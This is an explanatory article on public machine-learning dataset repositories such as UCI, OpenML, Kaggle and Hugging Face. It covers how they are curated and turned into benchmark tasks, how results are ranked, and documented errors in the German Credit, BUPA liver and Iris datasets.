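# Open dataset repositories as machine-learning benchmarks: how OpenML, UCI and similar collections are curated, and their known biases

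## What benchmark repositories are and how researchers use them

A benchmark repository is a public collection of datasets, with descriptions, that researchers use to test machine-learning methods. The best known are the UCI Machine Learning Repository at the University of California, Irvine, the academic platform OpenML, and the commercial sites Kaggle and Hugging Face. The term comes from *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) by Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, who write partly from experience as curators of the UCI collection. They note that these collections differ from ordinary scientific archives. A biologist searches an archive for data on a particular organism, whereas a machine-learning researcher often wants a certain number of rows and columns and a certain kind of prediction problem, and may care little what the rows describe.

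Researchers who propose a new method typically download some datasets, run the new method and several established ones on each, and report which did best. The established methods' results are called baselines, and the new method has to beat them. The usefulness of the comparison depends on metadata, the structured description of each dataset's source, columns, licence and intended use. It also depends on curation, the work of deciding what a collection admits, corrects, selects and withdraws.

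### Learning from a table

Most of the measured evidence about these collections concerns tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a measured property. An invented example with ten of a bank's past borrowers can show how a test works.

| Borrower | Income ($000) | Other debt ($000) | Years in job | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 4 | 6 | yes |
| 2 | 31 | 12 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 44 | 9 | 3 | yes |
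| 4 | 27 | 3 | 8 | yes |
| 5 | 38 | 15 | 2 | no |
| 6 | 61 | 20 | 10 | yes |
| 7 | 29 | 11 | 4 | no |
| 8 | 35 | 5 | 1 | yes |
| 9 | 48 | 18 | 2 | yes |
| 10 | 33 | 13 | 5 | no |

Income, debt and years in the job are the features, the columns a model receives as input. The last column is the target, which the model must predict. In supervised learning, a program uses rows whose target is known to find a rule for predicting the target from the features. If the target is a category, the task is called classification, which Olson, La Cava and colleagues (2017), in *PMLB*, define as finding a mapping from a vector of features to one of K class labels, given N labelled examples. Predicting a number, such as the sum a borrower will repay, is called regression.

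A rule may fit the rows it was learned from but fail on new ones, so researchers divide the rows into a training set and a test set, which is called a train-test split. Suppose the program learns from borrowers 1 to 6. The rule "debt above 10 means no repayment" is right for five of the six and wrong for borrower 6, who owed 20 and repaid. Adding a second condition, "unless income is above 60", makes it right for all six. On borrowers 7 to 10, who were not used in training, this longer rule is right for three of four, because borrower 9 repaid despite a large debt. The test score is therefore 75%, compared with 100% on the training rows. With only four test borrowers, the score is also unreliable, since one more or one fewer correct prediction changes it by 25 points.

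Most methods have settings that the researcher must choose before learning starts. Here the setting is the number of conditions a rule may contain. Trying one, two and three conditions on the test rows and keeping the best would spoil the test, because those rows would have helped choose the model. In holdout validation, the researcher instead reserves some of the training rows, say borrowers 5 and 6, and picks the setting that does best on them. Cross-validation repeats this with different portions of the training rows. The program learns from borrowers 1 to 4 and is checked on 5 and 6, then learns from 1, 2, 5 and 6 and is checked on 3 and 4, and so on. The researcher averages the results for each setting and picks the best. Finally, the program learns again from all six training rows with the chosen setting and is tested once on the test rows.

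A random split is fair only if the rows are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning they are unrelated draws from one unchanging source. If several rows belong to the same household, or if the bank wants to predict repayment by next year's borrowers after a recession, a random split makes the test easier than the real task. Leakage also inflates test scores. It occurs when the features or the split reveal information that would not be available in real use. For example, a column counting the reminder letters the bank sent each borrower would predict repayment very well, but that count does not exist when someone applies.

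A dataset can serve as a test once someone has chosen the target, permitted features, train-test splits and scoring rule. The dataset and these choices together form a task, and a fixed list of tasks that many studies share is a benchmark suite. Common scoring rules include accuracy and ROC AUC, which measures how often a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Log loss heavily penalizes confident wrong probabilities, and root-mean-square error is used for regression.

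Serious comparisons repeat the procedure on a large scale. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a living benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, meaning that its datasets, models and results have version numbers and its maintainers correct them after publication. It tests most methods with one default and 200 randomly drawn settings, judging each by cross-validation over eight portions of the training rows. It repeats this over different test splits, using thirty for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows, where luck matters more, and nine for the rest. The first round trained about 25 million models. The competitors included gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), which add up many small decision trees and are the usual strong rival to neural networks on tables, and tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many real or synthetic tables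 that can predict on a new table with little or no further training.

### From many scores to one ranking

Testing several methods on many datasets produces a table of scores, one per method and dataset, but readers want a single ranking of the methods. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, advised against averaging the raw scores to get one. An accuracy of 0.80 may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another, so the mean has no clear meaning, and one extremely good or bad result can outweigh all the others.

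Average rank avoids this. On each dataset the best method gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on, with ties sharing the mean of their places. A method's average rank is the mean of its ranks over all the datasets. Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, an older decision-tree program, on 14 UCI datasets. The version with default settings has an average rank of 3.14, and the version with two tuned settings 1.96. However, ranks don't show the size of a difference. On a dataset of lymph-node images, the default version scored 0.775 and the tuned version 0.875, while on a radar dataset they scored 0.882 and 0.898. On both datasets the default version ranks fourth and the tuned version first.

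To test whether such differences are more than luck when every method is compared with every other, Demšar uses a threshold that the gap between two average ranks must reach. The threshold is q times the square root of k(k+1)/6N, where k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets and q is a value from a statistical table. With four methods and 14 datasets, the threshold is 1.25 at the usual 5% level, so the largest gap, 1.18, is too small. If the researcher had planned only to compare each tuned version with the default, the threshold would be 1.16 and the gap would be large enough. Adding rows to the datasets does not lower the threshold, and halving it takes four times as many datasets, which is one reason researchers want large collections.

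A method's average rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose method A beats method B on one dataset and B beats A on a second, so both have an average rank of 1.5. Now add C and D, which score between A and B on the first dataset and below both on the second. A's average stays at 1.5 and B's worsens to 2.5, although neither method's results have changed. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, criticise inconsistencies in significance tests that rely on such averages.

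Newer leaderboards mostly use Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. Each dataset becomes a set of matches between pairs of methods, and the ratings are numbers chosen so that the differences between them predict who wins. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the expected share of wins for A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, a win rate of 91%, and a lead of 100 points means a win rate of about 64%. TabArena sets the scale by giving a rating of 1000 to a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings.

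Elo ratings also depend on which other methods are included in the comparison. TabArena fits all ratings jointly, as *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, so a published rating is specific to the set of methods compared. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) therefore warns that Elo values from different benchmarks are not on a common scale.

These summaries tend to favour methods that perform consistently over methods that are often the best. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) added imaginary competitors to the TabArena results. One that finished sixth on every dataset could take first place under both Elo and average rank, because every real model does badly on some datasets. Another finished either first or last, and even when it came first on more than half of the datasets, it stayed outside the top ten under four of the five main measures.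 Among 28 entrants, finishing first on half the datasets and last on the other half gives an average rank of only 14.5. Consistency also helps real models. RealMLP, a neural network that led the board when TabArena appeared, matched the best available performance on only two of the 51 datasets in the 2026 analysis. Rewarding consistency is probably right for someone choosing a safe default, but a high Elo is weaker evidence than it looks for someone who wants the best model for one particular dataset.

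### The collections

David Aha started the first of these repositories in 1987 as a PhD student at UC Irvine. He recalls in UC Irvine's *UCI Machine Learning Repository to Receive $1.8 Million Upgrade* (2019) that he began with a few datasets gathered by a fellow student, Jeff Schlimmer, and waited until there were at least 25 before publicising it. It was then an FTP archive, a directory of downloadable files. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a succession of librarians has maintained it since, and the current website dates from 2023. The collection has grown slowly relative to demand. It held 469 datasets by the time the librarians of 2019 took over and holds 690 now, while the grant proposal for the upgrade estimated 24 million visitors in 2018 alone. Iris, a set of flower measurements from 1936, is still first on the list of popular datasets.

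Later collections tried to save researchers some of the preparation. KEEL, hosted by the University of Granada, offers datasets already split for cross-validation, along with data and results from published studies. Olson and colleagues built PMLB, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, because UCI and Kaggle files came in so many formats that people left many of them unused. They gathered 165 classification datasets from UCI, KEEL, Kaggle and elsewhere, converted text values to numbers, named every target column "class", and left out datasets with missing values. *PMLB v1.0* (Romano, Le and colleagues, 2020) added regression problems and fuller metadata. Much of the data in these collections came from older ones, so datasets listed in several collections may well be the same.

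OpenML, which developed in the early 2010s, stores evaluation procedures along with datasets. Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2025) review its first decade in *OpenML*. They explain that a dataset can have many tasks, each with fixed splits. A "flow" describes an algorithm, and a "run" records the result of applying a flow to a task. Users run the algorithms on their own machines and upload the predictions, which the server then scores. Most of the platform's maintainers are volunteer PhD students and academics. OpenML reports more than 25,000 datasets and 15 million experiments. The dataset count needs some care because, according to Bischl and colleagues, over 17,000 drug-discovery datasets were added in 2016 alone.

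Kaggle dates from 2010 and is best known for prediction competitions. It had more than 800,000 users when Li (2017) announced its move to Google in *Welcome Kaggle to Google Cloud*. Hugging Face began hosting datasets later and operates on a larger scale. Its *Hub documentation* lists more than two million models and gives dataset counts ranging from 500,000 to 1.5 million. Its model collection is a model zoo, a public store of trained models that others download, compare or build on.

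The table below sets the six side by side, using the platform comparison in Bischl and colleagues and the repositories' own descriptions.

| Repository | Who runs it | Datasets | Tasks | Results | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | Librarians and faculty at UC Irvine | 690 | Kind of problem only | No | No |
| KEEL | Researchers at the University of Granada | Hundreds | Ready-made cross-validation splits | From published studies | No |
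| PMLB | University of Pennsylvania group, on GitHub | Hundreds | Target column marked | In the 2017 paper | No |
| OpenML | Academic volunteers, servers at Eindhoven University of Technology | Over 25,000 | Full tasks with fixed splits, and suites | Uploaded runs | Some, attached to runs |
| Kaggle | Google | User uploads | Competitions with private test data | Leaderboards | Yes |
| Hugging Face | The company of that name | Over 500,000 | Labels for kinds of task | On model pages | Over 2 million |

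### Many takers, few givers

The best figures on how researchers use such a platform come from the same OpenML review. Bischl and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers that cite any of four core OpenML publications and found 1,789. They divided the papers among themselves, read them and filled in a questionnaire for each. They excluded papers from 2025, because the year was not over, and some papers they could not get or read, which left 1,528.

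Of these papers, 1,127 (73.8%) used OpenML datasets in experiments, 194 (12.7%) used one of its benchmark suites, and only 66 reused stored experimental results. Only 23 (1.5%) uploaded a dataset. Members of the core team co-authored nearly 70% of those 23, compared with 11% of the whole sample, so only seven papers by outsiders contributed a dataset in a decade. The review attributes this to incentives, since building a dataset is laborious and has only recently earned much recognition, and authors who do build one tend to leave it on GitHub or their own website.

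Only a small share of the papers used a suite. Even if all of those also count among the dataset users, at least 933 papers picked their datasets some other way. Without a suite to fix the selection, researchers can choose freely among thousands of datasets, and Olson and colleagues warn that they may handpick the few on which their own method performs well. The count does not measure how often that happens.

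The people who run OpenML gathered these figures, which cover only papers that cite it. They miss anyone who loads an OpenML dataset through a programming library without citing the source, which must be common when the website has 300,000 unique users a year. The true ratio of users to contributors is probably even higher.

### What "A beats B" rests on

*Seldon TFM family* (2026), for example, reports that Seldon, a tabular foundation model, has an Elo of 1904 on TabArena, 94 points below the rival model LimiX-2-1016. By the formula above, LimiX should beat Seldon on about 63 datasets in 100.

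The gap may depend on how the models are scored. Seldon's developers keep a second leaderboard that uses the same splits but scores all 38 classification datasets by ROC AUC, whereas TabArena uses log loss for those with more than two classes. On the second leaderboard, Seldon+, a classification-only variant, is 22 points below LimiX and 6 points above Kumo-Tabular. Seldon is behind both on TabArena's official classification ranking. Some of the change must come from the different model and some may come from the different measure, but the two rankings don't show how much each contributes. The uncertainty interval for Seldon+'s rating, 1858 to 2073, is also far wider than its gap to either model.

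Benchmark scores depend on which tasks were selected. Erickson and colleagues started with 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, all of them IID and with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. LimiX's lead on these datasets is little evidence of how it would perform for a clinic with 200 patients, which has too few rows, or on next year's borrowers, whose data may not follow the same distribution as the training data.

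Benchmarks also differ in how they turn a dataset into a task. Erickson and colleagues found benchmarks that used the same dataset name and source but different features or even different targets, so comparing their results was often invalid. Sometimes researchers predict the wrong target. Longjohn and colleagues describe a UCI dataset of blood tests for liver trouble, in which the proper target is the number of drinks a person has per day. The last column only marks which rows the dataset's creators meant for training and which for testing, but many highly cited papers mistook it for the diagnosis and reported how well their methods predicted it.

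Errors can also be present in the original deposit, which may have had little or no review. UCI has hosted a dataset on German bank customers since 1994, and its original documentation mixes up or misdescribes the codes of eight columns. It labels renters as home owners, for example, and home owners as people who live rent-free. The statistician Ulrike Groemping traced the original papers and donated a corrected version in 2019, after researchers had used the faulty one for 25 years. A model trained only on the code numbers may predict just as well with the wrong labels, so an error like this can leave a ranking unchanged but invalidate any conclusion about what makes a borrower risky.

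Benchmark results can also be misleading if the test data influenced how a method was designed or trained. Bischl and colleagues worry that repeated use of public test rows may gradually fit methods to the tests, though they know of no documented case. Pretrained models raise a more direct problem, contamination, in which the pretraining data includes benchmark data. The tabular foundation model TabDPT, for example, was pretrained on OpenML datasets. If one of those datasets, or a copy under another name, appears in a test, the model's score on it may partly reflect memorization.

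## How datasets enter a repository and how they are described

A dataset enters a repository when someone submits it, and later users often know little about it beyond what the contributor wrote. UCI approves each donation before releasing it. OpenML, Kaggle and Hugging Face let any registered user publish, which has made them far larger, but most checking happens after publication.

### Donating to UCI

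The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Donation Policy* requires donors to have explicit permission to make their data public. If someone else collected the data, that person must consent to the donation. Donors must also remove any personally identifiable information before donating. Once UCI approves a dataset, it assigns a DOI, a permanent identifier that papers can cite, unless the dataset already has one. The dataset also gets a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0), which allows anyone to share and adapt it for any purpose as long as they credit the source.

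These conditions protect the people in the data and the people who collected it, but they don't require the description to be correct, so errors in it get through unless a librarian notices them. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *About* page currently lists two librarians, Coen Adler and Saatvik Kher.

The current website describes datasets in a more orderly way. Each dataset page has a table that lists every column with its role (feature, target or other), type, unit, description and a note on missing values. The plan for the 2019 upgrade, recorded on Grantome, a database of research grants, included richer metadata and links from datasets to the papers that use them.

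PMLB combines human approval with automatic checks. Romano and colleagues explain that when a contributor adds a dataset, software computes summary statistics, creates a metadata template and writes a report on the contents. The report flags duplicate and missing values, as well as columns that contain the same value in every row. The dataset joins the public list once the maintainers approve it.

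### Uploading to OpenML

On OpenML, users can publish a table they have already loaded in Python or R with a few lines of code. OpenML's *Creating and sharing datasets* also describes a web form that accepts common file types such as CSV and Excel. The form requires a name, a description and a licence. The creator, the collection date, the original web address, a paper to cite and the column that a model should normally predict are all optional. Uploaders can also mark columns that models should ignore, such as row numbers. Descriptions can contain very little information, as in one of the guide's code samples, where the whole description is "A dataset from me for you..."

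A new dataset has the status "in preparation" until an automatic check verifies it, after which it becomes active. According to older OpenML documentation, a site administrator did this check. The server also analyses the contents. The results listed in OpenML's *Data* include the numbers of rows and columns, missing values, measures of how informative the features are, and the scores of some simple models. These statistics help researchers search for suitable datasets and can reveal an empty column or a target that is suspiciously easy to predict. They don't expose errors in the description, such as tenants being confused with home owners, because the file looks the same either way.

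Most scrutiny of an OpenML dataset comes after publication. Users can edit descriptive fields such as the creator or the citation, and OpenML keeps the earlier text. Changing the default target or the list of ignored columns would alter what models learn, so only the dataset's owner can do that, and only while no task uses the dataset. Anyone else who finds a serious mistake can make a copy under their own name and correct the copy. Users report faults on a GitHub page, and a dataset with a severe fault can lose its active status, which removes it from ordinary searches but leaves it available for download. Bischl and colleagues would prefer a more direct system, such as a list of reported issues for each dataset.

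### Kaggle and Hugging Face

Kaggle and Hugging Face leave more of the format to the uploader. Both can issue DOIs. On Hugging Face, the description is a "dataset card", a page of text with labels, mostly chosen by the uploader, for things such as language and kind of task. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, collected the metadata of nearly every public dataset on the site on 1 December 2025, when there were 570,802. They found the labels less complete than the rest of the metadata and attributed this to the reliance on uploaders. Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,800 text datasets, 69% of which had an unspecified licence on Hugging Face.

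Users of the site created more than 32,000 datasets a month in 2025, according to *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026). If that pace has continued, the site now holds around 950,000. By comparison, UCI has accumulated 690 datasets over almost four decades, an average of fewer than twenty a year.

### The Croissant format

Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML now share a metadata format called Croissant, which lets a program load a dataset from any of the three without dataset-specific code. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (*Croissant*, 2024) built the format on Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines. The table below shows the four layers of a Croissant file for the ten bank borrowers from the previous section.

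| Layer | What it records | For the ten borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Name, description, licence, creators, version | "Bank borrowers", CC BY 4.0, version 1.0 |
| Resources | Files, their location, format and checksum | One CSV file and its web address |
| Structure | Columns, their types and the file each comes from | Income is a number from the second column |
| Semantics | What the parts mean for machine learning | "Repaid?" is the label, and borrowers 1 to 6 are the training set |

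The checksum is a short code computed from the file's contents, so changing a single digit in the file changes the code. An extension for "responsible AI" adds fields for how people collected and labelled the data, its intended uses and its known limitations. Arda and colleagues count 30 fields in version 1.1, 10 of them basic and 20 from the extension. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has made the extension compulsory for dataset papers in 2026.

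Governance rules prevent some biomedical and other data from being moved to a public platform. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a tool that produces Croissant files for such data. Croissant so far describes only datasets, but its developers are working on extending it to tasks and results.

By 2024 Croissant covered more than 400,000 datasets. It spread quickly because the platforms generate most of each file automatically. Arda and colleagues note that the automatic tools fill in only structural fields. Software can read file names, column names and data types, but it can't work out from a table why someone collected the data or whom they left out. A valid Croissant file is therefore weak evidence that anyone has documented the dataset properly.

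### How complete the descriptions are

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) make the most direct comparison of the platforms in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*. For 25 of the most popular datasets in each of four repositories, they checked whether the download page contained the answers to a list of questions, mostly drawn from an earlier proposal called *Datasheets for Datasets*. Very few of the hundred pages contained more than half of the applicable information. Hugging Face had the highest average and UCI the lowest, though the differences were small.

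The answers to individual questions differ much more. These are the percentages of datasets whose page had the information:

| Information | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or terms of use | 48 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Missing values | 0 | 12 | 100 | 88 |
| Recommended train-test split | 92 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| How the data were collected | 52 | 60 | 64 | 36 |
| When the data were collected | 4 | 48 | 12 | 12 |
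| Sampling, cleaning and labelling | 32 | 24 | 56 | 44 |
| Uses to avoid | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known corrections (erratum) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost every dataset has a given item of documentation when the platform computes it or has a fixed place for it. For example, all OpenML datasets have information on missing values because the platform counts them automatically. Rondina and colleagues conclude that repositories have considerable influence over what people document. Items that depend on uploaders remembering and being willing to provide them are scarce everywhere. The figures are somewhat old, since the study first appeared at a 2023 conference and Hugging Face had grown nearly tenfold since the data collection. They also count only whether a statement is present, so a completely wrong code table would still count as documentation.

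Some of the missing information can be found in the papers that introduce the datasets. Arda and colleagues checked 602 such papers, mostly for popular datasets on Hugging Face, to see which of the 30 Croissant fields could be filled in from each one. The average was 19.2 fields, or 64%. More than 90% of the papers discussed limitations and intended uses, which suggests that much of this material never reaches the download page. But fewer than a quarter gave the period in which the data were collected.

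An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 500 of these papers without human checks. Volunteers checked its answers for the other 102, where the average was 21.7 fields. The volunteers agreed well on most fields but not on "publisher", which some took to mean the website hosting the data and others the conference or the creators' university. The sample is also mainly images, text, audio and similar data, and many of the older tables on UCI have no comparable paper.

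### Who had data to give

These collections contain the datasets that people had and were willing to share, with no planned list of subjects to cover. Much of OpenML's early growth came from bulk imports of older repositories in 2014 and 2015, and Bischl and colleagues describe it as the first platform to give unified access to most of those collections. The imports were convenient for users, but they also carried over earlier donors' choices and descriptions. For example, the OpenML description of Hofmann's *German Credit dataset* (1994) cites UCI as the source and repeats parts of UCI's text word for word.

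A single research project contributed the more than 17,000 drug-discovery datasets that OpenML gained in 2016. Each relates the structure of molecules to their biological activity. The researchers wanted to predict which algorithm and which numerical representation of molecules would work best for a given problem, so they uploaded data in several representations. OpenML reports just over 25,000 datasets in all, so this project probably accounts for about two thirds of them, and a random sample of OpenML datasets would consist mostly of molecular data.

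Recent donations to UCI also seem to reflect what individual research groups happened to be working on. The newest entries on the repository's home page include movement data from 30 healthy people aged 19 to 23, heart and lung sounds recorded from a training dummy, and photographs of leaves grown at London South Bank University. Each may be a good dataset, but together they are not a representative sample of the problems people apply machine learning to.

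### German Credit

The German Credit data describe 1,000 loans made by a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. UCI's documentation mixed up renters and home owners, as the previous section explained, and also reversed the codes for foreign workers. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey by Fabris and colleagues, points out the odd result that fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a regional German bank appear to be German.

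The most damaging error was in the column combining sex and marital status. The code table on the page for the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) gives one code to women who are divorced, separated or married, but single men actually have the same code, so no one can recover a borrower's sex from the data. Groemping found the errors by comparing the UCI file with a copy that the University of Munich had put online in 2010 and with other German-language sources. Her corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), describes the errors in the original as "severe".

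Researchers who study algorithmic fairness had been using this column to separate men from women, and many continued to do so. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) splits it into two columns, one for sex and one for marital status. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 310 women, of whom 109 defaulted, and 690 men, of whom 191 defaulted. These counts give default rates of 35.2% for women and 27.7% for men, but the 310 "women" include an unknown number of single men, so the 7.5-point gap is not a difference between the sexes. The dataset therefore can't show whether a method that produces equal outcomes for these two groups treats women fairly.

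The damage is hard to repair because the faulty version is still the one people find. UCI's page for it shows the old code table with no warning, and several R packages include copies. Citing the survey by Fabris and colleagues, *Representation Fidelity* (2026) reports that 35 fairness papers used German Credit, making it the third most popular dataset in that field. The paper then adopts German Credit for a new collection of loan applications and gives the clear encoding of its features as one reason.

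### BUPA Liver Disorders

The errors in German Credit can leave a comparison of accuracies intact, but the misreading of the BUPA liver dataset invalidated comparisons. As described in the previous section, many papers mistook the column marking the train-test split for a diagnosis. The dataset comes from BUPA, a British health company, and has 345 rows, each giving one man's blood tests and daily number of drinks. The notes that accompanied the donation, BUPA Medical Research's *BUPA liver disorders* (1990), were vague about the last column, "selector"; they included the remark that "drinks>5 is some sort of a selector on this database". The mistake was easy to make because the title was medical and the column contained only ones and twos.

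Correcting the record took 26 years. In *Diagnosing a disorder in a classification benchmark*, McDermott and Forsyth (2016) report that many hundreds of papers had used the data as a classification benchmark, a large majority of them with an unsuitable target. Forsyth was well placed to judge this because he had donated the data.

Papers that predicted the selector measured how well a method could guess which rows BUPA had set aside. If BUPA divided the rows at random, there was nothing to learn, and any difference between methods was luck. If it followed some rule, the scores measured how well each method recovered that rule. Either way, the scores are not evidence of how well the methods predict liver disease, and new results with a better target can't make the old ones valid. A study that averaged over many datasets would be less affected, because the BUPA data would be only one of them.

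UCI has handled *Liver Disorders* (1990) better than German Credit. Its page now marks drinks as the target and warns that no column records whether a man has a liver disorder. Anyone who wants a classification task should divide the number of drinks into high and low, as Forsyth did in 1986. OpenML's description has the same warning, as does *Liver disorders*, a copy on the German mathematics portal MaRDI. However, KEEL's *Liver Disorders (BUPA) data set* still has six features and two classes, and describes the task as deciding whether a person suffers from alcoholism. Researchers who use KEEL's copy are likely to repeat the mistake.

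### Iris

The Iris dataset had been in use for years before researchers discovered that several widely published copies disagreed about some of the flowers' measurements. Longjohn and colleagues compared three versions. In the original data, flower 90 has a petal length of 4 centimetres, but one of the other copies has 5. The third copy has the correct value for flower 90 but errors in two other rows. It gives flower 35 a petal width of 0.1 instead of 0.2, and flower 38 a sepal width of 3.1 instead of 3.6 and a petal length of 1.5 instead of 1.4. These errors make the measurements of the two flowers identical.

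Longjohn and colleagues conclude that the accuracies in many published papers are not necessarily comparable. The effect on any one score is probably small. Iris has 150 flowers, so one different prediction changes overall accuracy by two thirds of a percentage point, and no two of these copies differ in more than three flowers. A changed row can also slightly alter what a model learns. These differences might reverse the order of two nearly level methods, but they could hardly make a poor method look good. The larger problem is that readers can't correct for the differences when a paper names the dataset only as "Iris", because they can't tell which version it used. A Croissant checksum would show that two copies differ, but someone would still have to check the 1936 publication to see which was right.

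### Should a repository review its contents?

People who run repositories disagree about how much they should check the datasets they host. The operators of Zenodo and Mendeley, which archive research data from all fields, see their role as providing infrastructure and don't review content. OpenML's maintainers also don't formally review datasets before publication, because they consider open sharing a founding principle of such a platform. They admit that this lets errors in, so they let the community correct datasets after publication and have experts assemble curated collections, where inclusion serves as a mark of quality. A user of OpenML-CC18, for example, has to trust the selection of its 72 tasks but can ignore the quality of OpenML's other datasets.

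Longjohn and colleagues argue that repositories should do more before release, including at least some basic ethical checks. They note that creators have little incentive to do this work. In one survey they cite, only 5 of 100 papers introducing datasets with human subjects mentioned an ethics review. A repository is also the one place that every dataset passes through on its way to users, whereas a later correction has to reach copies that have already spread. German Credit and BUPA are good evidence of this problem.

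Lack of expertise is the main obstacle to reviewing datasets, as Longjohn and colleagues acknowledge. An archive for a single discipline can call on people who know the subject, but a general repository receives data on anything from blood tests to rice yields. They suggest asking for a peer-reviewed paper with each dataset, sending datasets to an outside network of curators, or recruiting volunteer editors as academic journals do. All of these would mean more work for donors, and OpenML already attracts few. If the process became too slow, researchers might put their data on GitHub instead, where nobody would review it.

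Reviewing datasets when they are deposited would also miss mistakes that users make later. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) describe prominent studies using OpenML data that chose models by poor methods, overlooked strong baselines or prepared the data inappropriately. They argue that repositories could help prevent such mistakes, which would make repositories responsible for the advice that accompanies the data as well as the data itself. Lennart Purucker is also an author of the OpenML review, so this criticism comes partly from the platform's own contributors.

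The three faulty datasets suggest that even a modest review would catch some errors. A librarian with no training in finance could notice that a German bank had hardly any German customers, and asking Forsyth about the selector column might have prevented mistakes in hundreds of papers. The errors in Iris are harder to catch, because checking it means comparing every number with the original publication. UCI receives a few donations a month, so two librarians could reasonably ask such questions there. Hugging Face would need to ask them about a thousand datasets a day, so its review would have to be largely automatic.

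AI models can already draft much of the metadata. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems for extracting it from papers, and the best one had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the whole paper in a single pass. They still found such systems far from reliable on longer answers, which require combining information from different parts of a paper. Newer models may well do better, but they can only extract what someone has written down and supplied. For German Credit, for example, the correct codes were in German-language sources that nobody had attached to the dataset.

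## How a dataset is turned into a test task

Even a correctly described dataset becomes a test only once someone chooses what to predict and which records to test on. With the bank's ten borrowers, a researcher could predict who repays or how much someone already owes, and there are 210 ways to pick four borrowers for the test set. OpenML stores these choices separately from the data, so anyone can see which ones a test's creator has made and which remain open.

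### OpenML's objects

Bischl and colleagues explain that OpenML divides an experiment into datasets, tasks, flows, runs and collections. A dataset fixes the rows, the columns and each column's type. By default, OpenML's training sets omit any columns the uploader has marked to be ignored.

An OpenML task adds the kind of problem, the target and the train-test splits to a dataset. The kind of problem, such as classification, regression or survival analysis, determines which other fields the creator fills in. According to OpenML's *metadata definition*, the server rejects a task that matches an existing one in every field. The scoring rule is optional because the server calculates many measures for each result. A task can override the dataset's default target. OpenML gives the example of MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Most tasks are to predict the digit, but someone could create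 one to predict the value of pixel 257 from the digit and all the other pixels.

A flow describes an algorithm or a whole pipeline and lists the software it needs and the settings a user can change. A run is the result of applying a flow to a task. It contains the predictions, the settings used and sometimes other information, such as the training time. Runs on the same task can be compared even if different people upload them years apart, because they use the same test rows. Sharing runs this way takes some effort, since OpenML accepts a run only if its task and flow are already on the platform. Bischl and colleagues consider this a substantial hurdle, and only 27 of the 1,528 papers they reviewed uploaded experimental results.

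In OpenML, a collection groups objects of one type. A collection of tasks is a benchmark suite and a collection of runs is a study, although OpenML's *Benchmarking* warns that the programming interface calls both studies.

In the bank example, the ten rows are the dataset. Learning from borrowers 1 to 6 and predicting "Repaid?" for borrowers 7 to 10 is a task. The program that searches for rules is a flow, and its four predictions, three of them correct, are a run.

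### What a task leaves open

A task specifies which rows are for testing but not how to use the remaining rows to choose a model's settings. Two researchers following the same task might use different methods, such as holdout validation and cross-validation. This choice can change scores and rankings, as a later section shows.

Preprocessing, the preparation of columns for use by a model, is also mostly up to the researcher. For example, TabArena converts a date into separate columns for the year, month, day and day of the week. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets with timestamps removed. A model tested on the same data in both benchmarks could use the date only in TabArena.

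Researchers must also decide how to represent categories. They can number them, so that "teacher" becomes 1, "nurse" 2 and "driver" 3, or give each its own yes-or-no column. Numbering is compact but places "nurse" halfway between "teacher" and "driver". In TabArena, Erickson and colleagues number the categories for the random forest, give the linear model a column for each category, and remove categorical columns for the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar training rows. A score on the leaderboard therefore measures a model together with its preprocessing.

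Researchers don't always agree on which columns are categorical. Grinsztajn and colleagues counted columns with only two values as categorical in their popular 2022 suite of 45 datasets. Tschalzev and colleagues, in their 2025 critique of how researchers use OpenML, point out that without those columns, only two of the suite's 17 classification datasets have any categorical columns. They advise against using the suite to compare models on numerical and categorical data separately.

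They also found that for many OpenML datasets the list of columns to ignore is missing or incomplete. A researcher who downloads hundreds of datasets by program probably won't notice a leftover ID column, though someone inspecting a single dataset might. Some columns that should be ignored reveal the target, which the section on leakage covers.

### Wrong task types

The settings that a task specifies can be wrong. While assembling TALENT, Ye and colleagues found 22 OpenML datasets labelled as regression problems even though their targets had only two values. Some of the errors are obvious from the datasets' names, such as "Is-this-a-good-customer" and "law-school-admission". After reading the descriptions, the team changed all 22 to binary classification. The mistake probably arises when an uploader stores "no" and "yes" as 0 and 1, which software then reads as ordinary numbers.

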